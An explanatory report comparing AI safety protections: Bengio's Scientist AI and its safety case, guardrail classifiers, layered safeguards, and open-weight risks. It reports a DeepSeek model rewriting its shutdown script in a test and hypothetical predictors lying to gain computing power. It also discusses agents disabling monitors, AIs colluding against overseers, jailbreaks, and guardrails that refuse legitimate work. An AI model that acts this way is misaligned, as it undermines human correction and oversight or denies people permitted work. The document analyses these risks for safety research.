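The updated probability is called the *Bayesian posterior*. The example oversimplifies how leading chatbots work, since they do more than count opinions. Wiblin pointed out in the interview that they rarely endorse conspiracy theories, and Bengio agreed that they may represent the truth internally. But he argues that users still get the answer some persona would give, and that the models still reproduce biases most people share.

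Bengio and colleagues require a training objective, J, that is zero when the predictor's answers, Q, match the posterior, P, and positive otherwise:

J(Q) = 0 if Q = P, and J(Q) > 0 if Q ≠ P

They do not prescribe a formula. The KL divergence that Qi and colleagues used to compare two models has this property for a single question. If the posterior is 1/3, the divergence is about 0.29 for an answer of 0.70, about 0.01 for 0.40, and zero only for 1/3.

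Nobody can calculate the posterior for every statement a person might ask about, so training cannot compare the predictor's answers with it directly. The plan is to penalise inconsistencies instead. If the predictor gave X a probability of 0.70 but also gave the three numbers in the example, its answers would contradict one another, and training would adjust them until they were consistent. The answers must also explain the data, because a set of beliefs can be consistent and wrong. It is an open question how close a large neural network would get to the posterior this way.

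### No reward for the effects of an answer

A model that only answers questions can still learn to manipulate people if its training rewards the wrong thing. Bengio gave 80,000 Hours the example of a predictor rewarded for the accuracy of its future predictions. It could earn more reward by lying now to get more computing power for a better version of itself, or by making the world easier to predict, which eliminating people would do.

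Bengio's rule against this is called *consequence invariance*. Training may reward the predictor for explaining a fixed set of past data, but not for anything its answers cause after release. Developers also may not choose between saved versions of the model based on what happened when people used them. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers without being rewarded for causing them. Developers can also record what happens after release and add it to the data for a new training run.

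A commercial developer might find this rule hard to follow, because companies normally keep the versions customers like and drop the ones they don't, which selects models by their consequences.

Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically and illustrate it with a marker on a number line. The marker moves one step left or right each turn, and the probability that it moves right is whatever the predictor forecasts, within limits of 0.25 and 0.75. Because each forecast sets the probability it predicts, a predictor could steer the marker while always being accurate. To bring the marker to +5, it would forecast 0.75 whenever the marker was below +5 and 0.25 whenever it was above.

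Nothing in the past distinguishes left from right in this example, so a consequence-invariant predictor must treat them as mirror images. If it forecasts 0.75 at −3, it must forecast 0.25 at +3. The plan for reaching +5 needs 0.75 at both positions, so the rule excludes it. But the rule allows a predictor to steer the marker towards 0, because that plan is the same when mirrored. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse. Because a half-trained predictor will make lopsided errors anyway, they require the training process to respect the symmetries. They concede that outside testers would struggle to check this.

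Some honest forecasts also affect what they predict. Suppose that publishing a probability q that a candidate will win an election changes the real probability to 0.2 + 0.5q. Only q = 0.4 would still be right after publication. In other cases, several different answers would each be right once published. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between them to the software around the predictor, which must follow written rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the answer with the lowest risk of harm.

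### What the safety case proves

The July 2026 paper is a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. It concerns a predictor that checks its own answers. Before releasing an answer, the system uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. It then compares the two probabilities in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold. For example, an increase in probability from 0.1% to 1% raises the log-odds by 2.3.

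Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if its answers together would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a chosen limit despite these checks. The harms they have in mind, such as escaping human control, would usually require the predictor to underestimate the danger many times in a coordinated way.

They then sort all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their loss, the value of J. Their main theorem is

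probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C is the most that training can multiply that share by. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof is a few lines long because it only adds up the bands. The only difficult part is showing that R and C are small, and neither can be calculated directly in practice.

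Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small by imagining a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. The predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users, or 10,000 in all, to let the chatbot seriously harm them. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues call this number illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. But without independence, the number could be vastly larger. If a single mistaken belief, such as that flattery is harmless, caused all 10,000 errors, the share could be as high as 1%. They accept that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, but expect it to be rare, partly because it would conflict with other things the predictor had learned.

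The argument about C is that training never receives a signal about consequences, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This is a good reason to expect less deliberate steering than reinforcement learning produces, but it doesn't quantify the accidents. If R were one in a trillion and C were a trillion, the theorem would guarantee nothing.

The theorem compares a trained predictor with random ones that have the same loss. A random network that happened to predict the world as well as a trained one would be highly capable, and so rare that researchers could not expect to find one and examine it. The guarantee is therefore weaker than Bengio's description to 80,000 Hours suggests. He had described it as protection against anything a randomly initialised neural network could not do, and an ordinary network of that kind can do almost nothing.

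A simpler result in the paper does not need R or C. If training continued until the predictor matched the posterior, and the posterior's own checked answers were safe, the system would be safe too. Real training always stops before that point, and the main theorem is an attempt to cover those cases.

### What it assumes and what it leaves out

The safety case depends on data and starting beliefs that nobody has selected in order to steer the result. The software that tags the data must rarely mistake a claim for a fact. Bengio and colleagues specify what this software should achieve but have not published a finished method for it.

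Somebody also has to define the harm. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a description in ordinary language is enough, because ambiguity would make the predictor less certain, and the system would then probably reject the request. The argument also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, which is not always true in an emergency.

Another assumption is that small risks will not add up to a large one. Suppose the system released 1,000 answers that each raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, and that these increases added up. The probability of the disaster would then rise from one in a million to about 2%, although every answer looked acceptable by itself. Bengio and colleagues say a real deployment would need a limit on the total, but they leave its design to future work.

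The safety case excludes the following:

- deliberate misuse by people;
- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power;
- jailbreaks and other hostile inputs;
- agents built on top of the predictor;
- several predictors that interact.

These exclusions cover most of the attacks described earlier. The theorem gives no assurance, for example, that the guardrail would catch a disguised request for a mustard gas recipe. Bengio also told 80,000 Hours that a person who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which summarizes the paper, describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It also claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The paper gives reasons to hope so, but a system that withholds doubtful answers would be less useful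 whenever it withheld a harmless one.

### Would its answers be honest?

Training a model to give true answers does not necessarily make it honest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a truthful answer as one that is true, and an honest answer as the one the model considers most probable. A model that wrongly believed a bridge was safe would be honest to say so, but a trainer who rewarded only true answers would penalise that answer, and the model might learn to say things it does not believe. The trainer cannot easily check whether this has happened, because nobody can read a large model's beliefs directly.

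Researchers call this problem *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). Scientist AI avoids part of it by putting the hidden statements in ordinary language, so that a user can ask about them. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) argued that such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. Its explanations should also be harder to fake than a chatbot's written reasoning, because the probability of each step feeds into the final answer, and training penalises steps that do not fit together.

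Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network could still hold beliefs that it never puts into words. They also use "honest" in a narrower sense. They call a predictor honest if its answers come only from the data, its starting beliefs and its design, and not from any interest in the result, so an honest predictor can still be wrong.

### Three routes and their costs

Bengio described three ways to put the idea to use:

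| Route | Cost | Covered by the mathematical guarantees? |
|---|---|---|
| Add a predictor to existing agents as a guardrail | Up to about double the computing power, if the predictor is as capable as the agent | Only if its developers train it from scratch under the theorem's conditions |
| Fine-tune an existing model on the new objective and data | Much less than training from scratch | No |
| Train a full-scale model from scratch | Billions of dollars | Yes, if it meets the conditions; agents need a further argument |

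Bengio expects early versions of the guardrail to be "scrappy" and probably not to meet all the conditions. If they don't, the first step of his plan would also lack a mathematical guarantee, and buyers would have to judge it by testing, as they would any other guardrail classifier.

Fine-tuning an existing model loses the guarantee because the theorem depends on R, the share of dangerous predictors before training. R may be tiny if the weights are random, but an existing model has already learned to imitate people and perhaps to seek rewards. If 1% of such models were dangerous at the start, the theorem could not give a limit below 1%, however good the new objective was. Bengio still hopes to show that deception falls steadily as fine-tuning continues.

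Bengio does not expect training from scratch to cost much more than training an ordinary model of the same size, because it would use the same kinds of neural network and the same raw data. Tagging the data and using the Explainer would add to the cost. If the system averaged ten explanations with five statements each, it would evaluate about 50 statements to answer one question. It could skip this for easy questions, since the predictor can also answer directly.

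In April 2026, Bengio said that LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and expected hundreds of millions soon, mostly from governments. He considers that enough for a proof of concept, which might persuade companies or governments to pay for a full-scale model.

### Would it be capable enough?

According to Wiblin, the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI used to be that people want agents and it isn't one. Bengio now thinks developers could turn the predictor into an agent by asking it which action would probably achieve a user's goal without causing harm. The July paper leaves the safety of such agents to future work.

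If a predictor is so easy to turn into an agent, the two may differ less than Bengio suggests. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong made this point about *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, an earlier paper on Scientist AI. A program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as somebody plays its top-rated moves, though nothing inside the program has changed. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system can be an agent even if the predictor inside it is not. They propose keeping the goals in separate software that people can read. This makes the goals easier to inspect, but the system could still do harm because people can write bad goals.

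Another worry is that a system that never acts will learn less than one that can experiment. Bengio replies that a good predictor can estimate how much an experiment would reduce its uncertainty, so other software could use those estimates to choose experiments, with a guardrail to reject harmful ones. The predictor could learn practical skills, such as using a website, from records of what other agents did and what happened next. It would not practise them, though, and Wiblin noted that earlier models knew a great deal but needed a lot of extra training before they could navigate a web page.

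Scientist AI might also fail by being too cautious. If what it learned about proofs and programs did not carry over to psychology, it could answer most questions about people with probabilities near 0.5. Bengio would prefer that to false confidence, but a guardrail this uncertain about people would block a lot of ordinary work.

Bengio expects the system to be more capable than current models, though only an experiment can show whether it is. He reasons that it would learn causes, which stay the same when circumstances change. Wiblin doubted that it would be more capable, because companies would presumably have invested in the method if it worked better. Bengio answered that companies had not seen the mathematics, which he had not yet published, and that competition keeps them focused on small improvements to what they already do.

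### The missing experiments

Bengio wants to train small models, with fewer than 10 billion weights, from scratch on the new objective and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. He also wants to fine-tune larger models, but LawZero has found that most of the open-weight models it tried scored worse on standard tests after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers had trained them too closely to those tests. A drop in scores after fine-tuning would therefore not show that the new objective had damaged a model's abilities.

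Researchers could test the safety case by training many predictors from different random starting points, grouping them by loss and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would mean R is not small, but R might still be too large if they found none, because even a thorough search could miss rare cases.

In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed theoretical papers and a study of existing language models, but no results from a trained Scientist AI. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating parts of the system. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable article from November, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with the guardrail.

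Meanwhile, other researchers have shown how much fine-tuning can do without a new foundation. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent ways to correct ten faults, including deception and flattery, in small open-weight models. The agents could change the training data, the objective or both, but each method had only about 30 minutes on one chip. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

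share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improved from 0.40 to 0.55, for example, would have closed 25% of the gap. For all ten faults, the agents' best method improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The gains also appeared in models up to 4.7 times as large.

This experiment involved fine-tuning, not pretraining, so it provides little evidence about a model trained on a different objective from the start. It also covered only faults that existing tests can measure. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly for that reason, and contrast them with harder problems such as eliciting what a model knows, the kind of problem Scientist AI is meant to address.

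## Which protection works against which threat, and do they add up?

Nobody has yet trained a Scientist AI for outsiders to attack, but researchers have tested all the other protections. Add-on layers are most useful while the developer runs the model and attackers can only send it messages. Once somebody else has the weights, the only remaining protection is what the model did or didn't learn in training.

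The ratings in this table are rough judgements, because the studies behind them used different models and attacks.

| Protection | Misuse through a hosted service | Retraining of the weights | Model's own unwanted goals | Time to correct a mistake | Main cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail classifiers | Strong on the topics they cover | None | Partial | Hours to weeks | False refusals | Strong for misuse, weak for unwanted goals |
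| System-level filters | Partial | None | Partial | A day to weeks | Lost access and privacy | Moderate; few published catch rates |
| Activation steering | Partial | None | No test | Probably days; no documented case | Weaker abilities | Moderate, on open-weight models only |
| Filtering of pretraining data | Partial, for facts | Partial | Partial, in one small test | Usually the next model | Lost useful knowledge | Moderate, on small models |
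| Good conduct taught in pretraining | Partial | Weak | Partial, in simple tests | The next model, or late in training | Preparing the text; slightly weaker abilities | Weak; results conflict |
| Changed objective | No test | No test | No test | Probably the next model; no documented case | Billions of dollars at full scale | Theory only |

### What the ratings rest on

Guardrail classifiers are the only layer rated "strong" against misuse. Paid attackers have spent thousands of hours trying to break Anthropic's classifiers, with few serious successes, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But a classifier protects only against the dangers its policy covers.

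System-level filters are harder to rate because companies publish few figures on how much misuse the filters catch. Steering gets a lower rating than classifiers because CC-Delta, a steering method, stopped fewer jailbreaks than an ordinary classifier unless it steered hard enough to damage the model. Data filtering gives only partial protection because filters miss some documents and an agent may find the removed facts on the web.

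There is some new evidence on how well add-on layers protect against a model's own unwanted goals. In November 2026, the organisation Concordia AI tested whether a DeepSeek model would rewrite the script used to shut it down. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that it did so 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. That is a large reduction, but an off switch that the model tampers with about one time in eight is still unreliable. The test covered the guardrails as a whole, so it doesn't show whether a classifier or some other filter made the difference.

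No study has directly tested steering against unwanted goals. Activation capping kept models in character during conversations, but that is weak evidence that it could stop an agent intent on disabling a monitor. Data filtering is rated "partial" because Tice and colleagues found that removing most discussion of AI from the training data made a model choose bad actions less often. Teaching good conduct worked better in that experiment, but Baines and colleagues later found that a few contrary examples could undo most of the effect of similar training.

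Most of these methods need little extra computing power. Their larger drawback is that they make models less useful to people such as a toxicologist whose questions a classifier blocks, or a vaccine researcher whose model never learned virology.

### What stays behind when a developer publishes the weights

When a company publishes a model's weights, its classifiers, account monitoring and tool limits stay on its own servers. The company can also publish a guard model, which a hospital or bank may choose to install. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes external filters as trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. Users can leave out steering just as easily.

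Anyone who downloads the DeepSeek model gets the version that tampered with its shutdown script 40% of the time, unless they add their own guardrails.

In December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that treats hosted and open-weight releases separately. ChinaTechNews reports that a model approved for DeepSeek's hosted service will need a second approval before the company publishes its weights. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest model already available to download and with leading closed models. This is sensible, since publishing a model adds little danger if an equally capable one is already available. But if several developers each publish a model slightly stronger than the last, every release could look acceptable while the total danger rises a lot.

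OpenAI tested the danger more directly before it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how its researchers retrained the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. They gave it a web browser and had it practise on hacking challenges and tasks related to creating biological threats. The retrained model still performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level for biological risk.

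OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss is the right kind of test for open weights, because it assumes an attacker will remove every safeguard that can be removed. But the result depends on how well OpenAI did the retraining, and somebody with better data or more time might get further. It also applies only to gpt-oss, so later and stronger models need their own tests.

Few developers had reported anything similar. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight models of 2025. The documentation for six mentioned selecting training data for safety, if only in a sentence or two. Only gpt-oss's documentation included tests of harmful retraining, and none mentioned training the model to resist tampering. The survey dates from October 2025, and some developers may have done work they did not report.

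The same review finds that filtering out a whole scientific field protects a model more durably than filtering meant to change its behavior, such as its willingness to refuse. The retraining results from *Deep Ignorance* and from Li and colleagues fit this pattern. Filtering out knowledge still depends on how well the filter works, and the review cites a study that found one attempt ineffective for gpt-oss.

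Developers of biological models already rely on data filtering. Maiwald and colleagues cite Evo 2, a genome model whose developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and ESM3-open, a protein model whose developers left out a large set of viral proteins. Filtering suits these models because their developers can sort much of the data by species, which is far easier than deciding whether a web page about chemistry is dangerous.

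A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* calls the techniques for reducing the risks of open-weight models immature. As a precaution, developers can first release a model to a limited group or as a hosted service, and publish the weights only after watching how people use it. They can then correct mistakes while they still control the model. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

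### How quickly can a developer fix a mistake?

A developer can replace a guardrail classifier without changing the model it protects. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), training a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deploying it could take days. Anthropic expected to fix most weaknesses within one to ten days, but to need weeks or months for attacks that required a new kind of defence.

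To test this quick repair, the company split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red teaming into an older and a newer half. It used a language model to write variations on the older attacks and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

OpenAI has fixed other parts of its systems equally fast. Government testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which does tasks on a computer, and combined them with an attack on the model to take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company fixed the flaws within one business day. It also reports that OpenAI and UK AISI met roughly once a week between May and August 2025 to test and strengthen safeguards against biological misuse, and that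 UK AISI reported more than a dozen weaknesses in that time.

Some repairs take longer because it is hard to decide what to block. Anthropic needed several weeks to make Fable 5's biology classifier more precise. Fable 5's suspension over Amazon's jailbreak lasted 19 days, but the export controls also delayed its return, so Anthropic may have finished the repair sooner. Anthropic also warns that some jailbreaks may exploit a basic ability of the model and take a long time to fix.

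No one seems to have documented how long it takes to repair a released model by changing its pretraining. Training a leading model takes weeks or months, and the developer must also prepare the data first and repeat the post-training and safety tests afterwards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* adds that a mistake in the data may show up only at the end of a long training run, and the developer may then have to start again.

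Some pretraining mistakes are quicker to correct because the developer doesn't have to train a new model from scratch. The developer can restore knowledge that a filter removed by mistake, or add lessons in good conduct late in training.

Repair time largely determines how often an attacker can find an open hole. If a new jailbreak appears every 50 days and the developer takes 5 days to fix each one, then

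share of time exposed = 5 / 50 = 10%

If each repair had to wait six months for a new model, the system would always be exposed. In its 2025 report, Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available for at most one day in every five to ten. It considered this acceptable partly because an amateur trying to make a weapon would need help over weeks or months, so a repair would interrupt the work. Fast repair is much less useful against an agent that can delete a company's records in a few seconds.

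### Why two layers may not multiply

Suppose two layers each miss 5% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the second misses 5% of the attacks that pass the first, so together they miss

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

But attacks that fool one layer may be especially good at fooling the other. If 40% of the attacks that pass the first layer also pass the second, the two together miss

0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02, or 2%

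Out of 10,000 attacks, 25 would get through in the independent case and 200 in the other. The second layer is still worth having, because 500 would get through without it, but it is much weaker than its own 5% miss rate suggests.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the same relationship in terms of the correlation, ρ, between the two layers' failures:

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

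Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares each layer misses alone. If both are 0.05, a correlation of about 0.37 raises the share that both layers miss from 0.25% to 2%.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often real layers fail together. The test used 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that matched patterns in the text of an action. The others were language models that judged each action.

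| Layers | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed rules and one language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the language model failed almost independently, but about half of the actions that got past one language model also got past the other. A company would therefore gain more by adding the rules than by adding a second language model, even though the rules missed more when used alone.

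Improving a layer does not necessarily improve the combination either. When Yang added rules about cloud computing, the rule layer's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting actions sent to a human reviewer as missed. But the extra rules added no protection on top of any group of three language models, because they caught nothing the group had missed.

The rules had an advantage in this test because their developers had tuned them on some of the actions and added rules after others exposed gaps. On a separate set of actions, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous ones. Nobody was trying to evade the layers, but an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

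Alotaibi and Ahmed did use attacks that adapted to the defences. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, an old and weakly protected model, and attacked it with 100 harmful requests. The safeguards were a guard model, two probes, two simple text filters, a reminder to behave responsibly, and a method that runs several altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote on the answers. Without safeguards, the main attack succeeded 74% of the time.

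The guard model alone cut this to 3%, and all seven together cut it to 2%, a difference too small to be meaningful. Without the guard model, the other six together allowed 57%. The best of those six allowed 65% by itself, and the expected figure for all six, based on their individual results, was 47%. Combining them therefore gave less than half the expected improvement over the best one alone.

The extra layers burdened ordinary users with false refusals. The model refused 26 of 100 harmless requests with the guard model and 83 with the full set of safeguards. These requests were designed to resemble harmful ones, so the rates would be lower in everyday use. Of the 83 requests, 23 were refused only when safeguards were combined, because some safeguards changed the prompt or answer that others then examined. Developers therefore need to test the complete system, since testing safeguards separately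 can overstate its security and understate its false refusals.

The guard model's good result also depended on the attack. A different automated attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past the guard model 19% of the time.

### Do whole approaches to safety fail together?

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether entire approaches to AI safety share weaknesses. They imagine ten methods that each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the methods always fail together.

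They compare seven methods against seven conditions that could make a method fail, such as an AI pretending to share its developers' goals, or several AIs working together against their monitors. Three of the methods train a model with feedback from people, another AI or a weaker supervisor. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, largely because they adjust a model after ordinary pretraining. A company that used all three might have much less protection than it expected.

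Dung and Mai also consider Scientist AI and representation engineering, a family of methods that includes activation steering and circuit breakers. They think representation engineering could fail if a model learns to deceive early in training, or if safety training generalizes poorly to new situations. They think Scientist AI avoids both problems. Its main weakness, in their view, is that developers may not want it, because it would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. If they are right, steering and a changed objective would tend to fail for different reasons and could work well together.

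Dung and Mai's analysis, which they call exploratory, rests on argument rather than measurement. Some of their judgements look generous. They say there is no evidence that representation engineering significantly reduces a model's performance, but strong steering with CC-Delta later did. They also reason that Scientist AI would not deceive anyone because it would not be an agent, which assumes that the design works as intended. They do not assess guardrail classifiers or data filtering, the two protections with the best test results.

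### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested an add-on layer and a pretraining change on the same model, separately and together, against the same attacks. *Deep Ignorance* came closest by combining data filtering with circuit breakers, but circuit breakers change the model's weights, so they are not an add-on layer. Maini and colleagues tested safety pretraining with and without SafeBeam, but SafeBeam needs a specially pretrained model, so they could not measure its effect on an ordinary one.

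A proper test of whether two protections add up would need four versions of a model: one with no protection, one with a guardrail classifier, one with filtered training data, and one with both. Suppose every attack worked on the unprotected version, 5% worked on the version with the classifier, and 20% worked on the version with filtered data. If the two protections failed independently, 1% would work on the version with both. If 4% worked instead, most of the attacks that beat the classifier would also have beaten the data filtering. Several groups have already trained matching filtered and unfiltered models, so they could run this test by adding a downloadable guard model, without pretraining again.

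A disguised request may fool a classifier, but it can't give the model knowledge that a data filter kept out of its training text. This suggests that the two protections would fail on different attacks. But they could share gaps if a developer used the same list of dangerous topics to build both. If the list left out a particular poison, the filter would leave the recipe in the training text, and the classifier would let the model repeat it.

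## Does a temporary layer buy time for deeper fixes or replace them?

Money and researchers are limited, so a developer who wants both an add-on layer and a safer model has to decide which comes first. Bengio would start with the layer because it is quicker, and he expects it to give developers time to build the safer model. But a layer that works well could also make the safer model look unnecessary.

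### The case for patching first

Wiblin put the argument for patching to Bengio in their 80,000 Hours interview, and he thinks most people in technical AI safety reason roughly this way. Suppose that AI companies now run a 50% risk of disaster, and that fixing their worst mistakes would cut it to 10%, a drop of 40 percentage points. A perfect new method could then remove only the remaining 10 points, a quarter as much. Wiblin calls a 10% risk preposterous, but the argument holds whenever patches can remove most of the danger.

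Patches also protect people while somebody develops the better method. As an illustration with assumed numbers, suppose the risk of disaster is 5% a year without a guardrail and 1% with one, and a safer kind of model will be ready in five years. The chance of getting there without a disaster is

without the guardrail: 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

with the guardrail: 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95

The guardrail might slow the deeper work by making it seem less urgent. With these numbers, though, the safer model would have to arrive more than about 20 years late for the guardrail to do net harm, because the second figure takes about 25 years to fall to 0.77.

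That result assumes the yearly risk stays constant. If AI becomes more dangerous and both risks double every year, the chance of lasting five years is about 8% without the guardrail and 72% with it. If the deeper work took two years longer, the 72% would fall to 18%. If it took three years longer, the chance would fall to zero, because the yearly risk would by then have reached 100%. The guardrail is still far better than nothing if the deeper work stays on schedule, but it leaves little room for delay.

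Bengio replied that people should try both approaches, because they are "not mutually exclusive" and his would cost a fraction of what companies now spend. He added that, on a logarithmic scale, going from 10% to zero is infinitely better than going from 50% to 10%. Wiblin answered that he meant expected value.

Wiblin's measure is the natural one for a single gamble, but Bengio's case is stronger when the gamble is repeated. If companies release 20 generations of models, each with a 50% risk of disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster throughout is about one in a million. At 10% risk per generation it is 12%, and at 0.1% it is 98%. Patching would therefore raise the chance by 12 percentage points, and the deeper fix would raise it by another 86. The more generations a patch has to cover, the weaker the case for relying on it alone.

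Earlier in the interview, Bengio said that even a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable. By that standard, a patch that leaves a 10% risk is not enough, though it may still be the right first step. He wants what he calls an "anytime answer", a plan that produces something useful whenever time runs out.

### Why a stopgap might stay

Each improvement in a filter gives a company less reason to rebuild the model. Anthropic's classifiers once added 23.7% to the compute needed to run Claude and now add about 1%, while training a leading model from scratch is still extremely expensive. A good filter also hides evidence that might justify that expense. If it blocks a recipe for mustard gas, no customer or regulator sees that the model would write one.

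Safety layers also compete with deeper fixes for staff. In the month before launching Fable 5, Anthropic moved people from various teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards. It did not say which projects lost them, so deeper safety research may not have suffered, but long-term research rarely has the urgency of a launch date.

Researchers have measured how long some temporary fixes last in software. Programmers often leave a comment marking a piece of code as a shortcut they intend to repair. Researchers call this self-admitted technical debt, and they can trace when each comment appeared and disappeared. Bavota and Russo (2016), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Self-Admitted Technical Debt*, examined 159 projects and found an average of 51 such comments in each. The number grew over time because programmers kept adding shortcuts and left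 many old ones in place. On average, a shortcut survived more than 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code).

Maldonado and colleagues (2017) reported a more encouraging result in *An Empirical Study on the Removal of Self-Admitted Technical Debt*. Programmers in the five open-source projects they studied removed most of the shortcuts, and the median lifetime ranged from about 18 to 172 days across projects. The two studies are compatible because a busy project can go through 1,000 commits in a few months, and a few very old shortcuts raise an average much more than a median.

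Most removals in the second study were made by the person who had taken the shortcut, and programmers said they usually removed shortcuts while fixing a bug or adding a feature. AI companies get a similar opportunity whenever they train a new model, since they have to prepare the data anyway. But one programmer can often repair a shortcut alone, while the team that maintains a classifier cannot retrain the model it protects. The studies suggest that a stopgap will disappear when it is easy to remove and someone is responsible for it, but they can't be used to predict how long a guardrail will last.

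*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley and colleagues at Google, 2015) describes engineers who fix one model's errors by training a second model to correct its output. This is quick, but the second model then depends on the first one's mistakes. If engineers improve the first model, the second may go on correcting errors that no longer exist, and the whole system can get worse. The paper calls this an improvement deadlock.

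A guardrail that only reads text is fairly safe from this deadlock. Anthropic's probe is more exposed because it reads activations, whose meaning can change when the company trains a new model. But Anthropic can train a new classifier in under an hour, so the deadlock should be easy to escape. Sculley and colleagues were describing their experience as engineers and did not measure how often such deadlocks happen.

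Another comparison concerns the people who run the system. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the phrase *normalisation of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986. From the second shuttle flight onwards, engineers found that hot gas was damaging rubber seals in the booster rockets. The design did not allow for this, but the engineers gradually accepted the damage because the shuttles kept returning safely and each seal had a second one behind it. On the cold morning of the Challenger launch, both seals in one joint failed, and all seven astronauts died.

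Defence in depth encourages similar reasoning. If a jailbreak gets past a classifier but account monitoring would probably have caught the user, a company may record it as minor and get used to a steady supply of such cases. The comparison has limits. Vaughan chose a case that ended in disaster, so it doesn't show how often organisations tolerate a fault that never does serious harm. Outsiders also attack commercial AI models constantly and publish what they find, whereas almost nobody outside the shuttle programme could inspect the seals.

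### The climber and the chalk

Three philosophers argue that safety measures can be worse than useless. In Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, the main example is a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so giving it to her could turn a few broken bones into a death. Their argument about AI has four premises:

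- A safety failure will certainly happen. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
- People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is wrong. They do not apply the argument to precautions such as sterilising a scalpel, which does not make future scalpels more dangerous.

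An optimist would reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons for doubt. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. Safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, just as the inner rings of a dartboard are harder to hit, while causing damage requires no precision. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, chance would sometimes put danger ahead, and the later this happened, the worse the results would be.

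Another reply is to limit the damage when AI fails. Cappelen and colleagues think such attempts would suffer from the same weaknesses and might postpone the first failure until AI is stronger. But they make an exception for handles fixed to the rock, which could be a good idea overall because they would let the climber slow her fall, even though they would also help her go higher. Limits on what an AI agent can access may be similar, because they can prevent some accidents and contain others.

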